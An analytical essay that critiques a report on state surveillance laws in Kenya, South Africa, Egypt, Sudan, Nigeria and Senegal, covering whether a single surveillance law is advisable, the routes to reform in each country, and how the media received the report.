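The argument for a single surveillance law is that scattered provisions leave people unsure which rules apply. This can happen even within one statute, as in Kenya's anti-terrorism law. One part requires the police to get a senior official's approval and then a court warrant, and directs the court to consider whether the surveillance is necessary. Another part lets the national security organs, which include the police, intercept communications to disrupt terrorism, but does not specify how they should meet the tests of necessity and proportionality. A single law could apply the same tests to every agency. It would also give campaigners one text to challenge and improve, which Roberts called a "point of leverage".

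But a single law can also legalise wide powers, and Roberts and colleagues say Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 did so. The free speech organisation Article 19 called that act one of the most extreme surveillance laws in any democracy. Roberts and colleagues don't consider what the British example means for their first recommendation.

They could reply that they want a single law that includes the International Principles, but a government may pass the single law and leave the principles out. The risk is greatest where neither parliament nor the courts can resist the government. Egypt's government, for example, could gather all its existing powers into a new statute and present it as a response to the report. In the list of reforms for Egypt, Farahat instead asks parliament to amend or cancel the 180-day storage rule and to amend the telecommunications law, and elsewhere in the chapter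 recommends changes to the emergency law. This piecemeal approach seems safer than a dedicated law for Egypt, which only the synthesis recommends.

South Africa's experience supports the same conclusion, since a more comprehensive statute might have provided the legal authority that bulk interception lacked. The country's dedicated law, RICA, also left other ways to obtain data in place. Police can get metadata from an ordinary court under section 205 of the Criminal Procedure Act, without going to the judge who handles interception requests under RICA. A single law would be of little use unless it repealed such alternatives.

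Roberts and colleagues suggest revising Nigeria's Lawful Interception of Communications Regulations of 2019 so that they take precedence over all earlier Nigerian law. But the communications regulator issued these regulations under an Act of parliament. Such regulations cannot normally override Acts, including those on terrorism and cybercrime, so Nigeria would need a new Act.

### Different routes to reform

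Roberts and colleagues expect reform to happen differently in different countries because a law's usefulness depends on the people and institutions that can enforce it. In Kenya and South Africa, campaigners can bring a case, journalists can report on it, and judges can rule against the government. In Egypt and Sudan, courts and media are weaker and independent organisations have less freedom to operate. The authors say that activists in such countries will need other approaches that take their safety into account.

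For Egypt, Farahat suggests using the Universal Periodic Review, in which United Nations member states examine one another's human rights records and campaigners can submit reports. This moves some of the pressure outside the country, but the review cannot force a government to change its law. Farahat also wants the Egyptian parliament to set up a fact-finding committee on surveillance, which is a lot to expect from a parliament that had approved the Cybercrime Law only three years earlier. Roberts placed some hope in the constitutions of Egypt and Sudan, whose promises of privacy he described to Computer Weekly as "a potential point of resistance". That hope soon faded in Sudan, where the army overthrew the transitional government on 25 October 2021, four days after the report's launch.

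Nigeria and Senegal fit neither group well. Oloyede describes Senegal's courts as mainly independent but found no case there against state surveillance. Nigerian campaigners do go to court, but they lost twice on data retention. Both countries meet some of the conditions for reform through the courts, and the authors say little about what is missing.

### Reception

The report drew international coverage at its launch. RNZ, New Zealand's public broadcaster, carried a Reuters story under the title *Africa urged to wake up to growing state surveillance threat* (2021), in which Oloyede called the report "a wake-up call for everyone on the continent". Computer Weekly gave more space to the companies that sell surveillance technology. Both articles took their findings from the report and its authors, and neither quoted an outside expert on the quality of the research.

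Some of the publicity went beyond the evidence. The Institute of Development Studies announced that governments in all six countries were carrying out mass surveillance. The chapters prove this for South Africa, and for Egypt they describe a contract for software to monitor social media. For Senegal they mainly describe phone tapping, legal powers and the reported purchase of spyware, which targets individual devices. RNZ reported that Egypt's government had exploited "the lack of any surveillance law". Egypt has several laws that permit surveillance, but Roberts and colleagues said it lacked a single law with proper safeguards.

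In 2023 Nigeria enacted a general data protection law, which Oloyede had recommended. President Muhammadu Buhari had rejected an earlier bill in 2019. Nigerian legislators had been considering such a law for years before the report appeared, so the report probably contributed little to its passage.
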